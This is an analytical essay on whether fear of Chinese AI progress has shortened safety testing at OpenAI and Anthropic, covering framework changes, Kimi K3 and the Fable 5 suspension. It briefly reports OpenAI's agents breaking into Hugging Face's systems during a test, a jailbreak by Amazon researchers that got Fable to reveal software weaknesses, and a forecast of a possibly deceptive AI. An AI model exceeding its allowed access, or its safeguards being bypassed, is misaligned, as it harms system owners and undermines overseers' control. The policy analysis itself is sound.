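Since 2025 OpenAI has reportedly cut the time it gives safety testers, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do. The companies and their staff usually attribute such changes to competition, but the rivals they refer to are American or unnamed. No public record shows a company shortening a safety test because of a Chinese model.

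| Date | What the company shortened or relaxed | Reason | Rival in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI cut testing of its o3 model from months to days | Keeping pace with competitors, according to people involved | Meta, Google and xAI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them | The rival's release would already have raised the risk | Any developer |
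| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training | Competition and a lack of effective regulation | Any developer |

### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025 that OpenAI had cut back its safety testing. The report drew on eight people familiar with the work, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before its release in 2023, but testers of o3, a new reasoning model, got only days. One of these testers, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said that this was the time to be more cautious, not less.

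The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved told the newspaper OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That is plausible, since all three had released a major model in the previous eight weeks. Windows Central added a mention of DeepSeek when it covered the same report. DeepSeek may have increased the pressure, but OpenAI had shown o3 to the public in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1.

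Four days after the report, OpenAI gave a different reason for faster testing. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it could now improve reasoning models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up.

A shorter test can involve as much work as a longer one if more people do it. Twenty-five people working full time for a week put in about 1,000 hours, roughly what one person does in six months. But the newspaper's sources also said the testing had fewer resources and was less thorough, so OpenAI probably gave up some safety margin. Nobody has shown that a longer test of o3 would have found a serious danger.

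Former employees have mostly blamed competition in general. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote in January 2025 that companies cutting corners push even responsible ones to speed up. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what mattered most, but neither he nor Adler singled out China.

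Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gave China a central part in *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in April 2025. In it, an American company fears losing its lead to a Chinese project that is only months behind, so it keeps using an AI that may be deceiving it. The scenario is a forecast, not an account of something he saw at OpenAI.

### What the companies' rules say about rivals

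OpenAI's rule about rivals is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers models that could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or hacking. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area. It may do so only if it:

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk
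- announces the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to prove it

These conditions protect well against a false alarm about China. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so OpenAI could test one before acting on news reports about it. Kimi K3 was an obvious candidate for the rule, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. OpenAI has not announced any change in response to K3.

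An internal group of safety leaders at OpenAI judges whether the safeguards on each new model are sufficient, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave to that risk. If the group overestimated a Chinese model, it might accept weaker safeguards without anyone outside the company learning why.

The same update relaxed another rule for reasons unrelated to rivals. OpenAI stopped tracking political persuasion as a severe risk under the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it.

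OpenAI may soon change the clause on rivals. On 28 May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

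The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of what it expected its rivals to do.

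The policy does not mention China. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying its models the day before it published version 3.0, but it could hardly have rewritten the whole policy in a day. The new version also weakens safety less than it appears to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing if its models' safety required it.

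One promise in Anthropic's new policy could lapse if the company overestimates China's progress. The promise applies once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

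Anthropic would no longer have to wait if it wrongly believed that Moonshot was about to build such a model. Doubt would also be enough to release it, because the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Someone who assumed, as Michael Kuiken did, that China always keeps its best models hidden could never have that evidence. But the promise covers every competitor, so an American company close behind would also release Anthropic from it.

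### What companies did after Kimi K3

The weeks after K3's release in July 2026 are the best recent test of whether alarm about China leads companies to hurry. The alarm was intense, and at least one large company could have responded by cutting its safety work. No company has announced that it moved a release forward or shortened a test because of K3. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division all released new models by mid-September, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them hurried because of K3 without seeing their earlier schedules.

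OpenAI publicly slowed down. On 18 August, a month after K3, it announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It gave two reasons. During a test in July, its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. It also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability.

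OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the company's use of computing power. If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI did, six months of work would take about five weeks longer on the same chips. A company could easily accept that delay if it believed it was eight months ahead, but might not if it believed its lead was a few weeks.

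OpenAI paused despite the competitive disadvantage, when many people thought the lead over China was only weeks. This counts against the idea that fear of China automatically overrides safety, though a break-in by a company's own models is an unusually strong reason to stop. OpenAI might also have paused for longer if it had felt less pressure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said the pause hurt its competitive position and warned that a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

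One possible example in the other direction is a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report is right, K3's release in the same month would not show that it was the cause.

### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

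The American government has also held back American models while China was said to be catching up. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The date comes mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on innovation and security in advanced AI |
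| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls after Anthropic adds a new safeguard |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
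| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it is slowing development |
| 29 September | Several companies sign voluntary safety commitments with President Trump |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer, because Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to point out software weaknesses despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a weakness.

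When the government learned of this, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. They came back after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

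So the government did delay a leading American model over a safety problem, but it is doubtful that the delay improved safety much. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers already had access to the capability that the order withheld. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, and the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

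The government may still have feared foreign rivals when it issued the order. The order was aimed at foreigners, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote afterwards that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fear of other countries can lead a government to demand more safeguards as well as fewer, particularly when it worries that those countries will misuse or copy an American model.

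The timing also makes the episode a weaker test. The government lifted the controls more than two weeks before K3 came out. In June, the latest official estimate put the best Chinese model about eight months behind, so American officials could think they had time to spare. The belief that the lead had shrunk to weeks became widespread only in July, when Chow reported that it surprised many people in Washington.

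Even then, the alarm did not settle the argument in favour of speed. According to Chow, officials were still debating how tightly to control access to the best American models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies preferred Chinese models because they were cheaper, even though American ones were more powerful. Cutting safety tests would not have made American models much cheaper to use.

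The September commitments are better evidence because they came after the alarm over K3. But they were voluntary, and a company can sign such a promise without changing much.

Anthropic's preparations for Fable are stronger evidence that a company can add safety work under pressure from China. In the month before the launch, a few weeks after DeepSeek released V4, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside groups then spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards.

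### If the nearest rival is American

Much of the haste in AI may have little to do with China. American companies compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and their best models often come out within weeks of one another. Even if everyone at OpenAI knew for certain that China was eight months behind, the company would still have Google and Anthropic close behind it, and would still lose business if it spent three extra months on testing. On this view, a correct estimate of China's progress would barely change how fast American companies move.

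The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why, if it is applied to each rival separately. With an enmity of 0.5, an American rival 0.1 behind limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2, while a Chinese rival 0.4 behind would allow 0.8. If the leader wrongly believes that the Chinese rival is only 0.2 behind, that limit falls to 0.4, but the mistake has no effect because the American rival still limits the leader to 0.2.

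This objection fits most of the evidence on what companies have done. People inside OpenAI named American rivals when they explained the shorter tests, and Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge would apply even if China had no AI industry.

But the objection assumes that American companies have to keep racing one another. A law could require all of them to do the same tests, so none would lose ground to the others by being careful. If such a law removed the pressure from the American rival in the example, the Chinese rival would set the limit, and the leader's mistake would cut its own safety level from 0.8 to 0.4.

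Fear of China makes such a law harder to pass, because opponents can argue that it would help China win. Companies then give the lack of common rules as a reason they cannot be more careful alone. Anthropic cited weak regulation when it dropped its pledge, and wants governments to apply strong rules equally to all frontier developers. An exaggerated view of China could therefore reduce safety even at a company that has never changed a test in response to a Chinese model.

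Each part of this argument has some support, but it is hard to show that fear of China decided whether any particular law passed, since companies also oppose rules because of their cost. Fear of China has also not always prevented regulation. The Senate dropped the plan to discourage state AI laws, and by May 2026 OpenAI was publishing a document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

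The objection is therefore probably right about the shortened tests, since the pressure to shorten them came mostly from other American companies. Fear of China could have a larger effect on outside rules, because a single law can change every company's safety work at once, but the evidence for this effect is more indirect.

### The risk to talks with China

Fear of China can also weaken safety by making it harder for the American and Chinese governments to agree on rules. In July 2026 reporters warned that the dispute over K3 was putting American safety talks with China at risk. Xi Jinping responded to American accusations of copying by calling for "openness" in AI development.

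The talks survived in at least some form. Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". A more accurate estimate of K3's abilities might have calmed the dispute a little, because the claim that China had erased the American lead made the alleged copying seem more urgent. But the two governments were arguing mainly about how Moonshot had built the model, so they could have had the same argument even if everyone had agreed that K3 was six months behind.

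### Records that would show the cause

Outsiders usually see only the date of a release and whatever the company publishes about its tests. To show that an overestimate of China had shortened safety work, they would need three kinds of record:

- **dated test plans**, including the versions from before and after a Chinese release
- **release decisions**, with the reasons that the people in charge gave at the time
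- **the estimates those people had seen**, of American rivals as well as Chinese ones

For example, a company might have planned at the start of July 2026 to test a new model for six weeks. If its managers cut this to three weeks on 20 July and gave K3 as the reason, that would be good evidence that fear of China had shortened the work. If they had also relied on an estimate that K3 equalled their best model at hacking, the later British and American tests would show that they had overestimated it. The evidence that fear of China had shortened the work would be much weaker if Google had released a strong model in the same week.

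Researchers could also compare how much companies shorten their tests after surprise releases from American and Chinese rivals, across many releases. If the cuts are about the same, fear of China in particular adds little. Larger cuts after Chinese releases would suggest that it matters, as long as the models were similarly impressive.

Some of these records probably exist. OpenAI's framework requires the company to document the reports its safety group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Anthropic gives at least 200 employees unredacted versions of its reports on its models' risks and lets outside reviewers see the redacted parts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

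None of these documents has to include the original test schedule or the company's estimate of its rivals, and both would be easy to add. No AI company has published a record like the Air Force's, which helps historians connect the missile gap to the growing number of Atlas squadrons.
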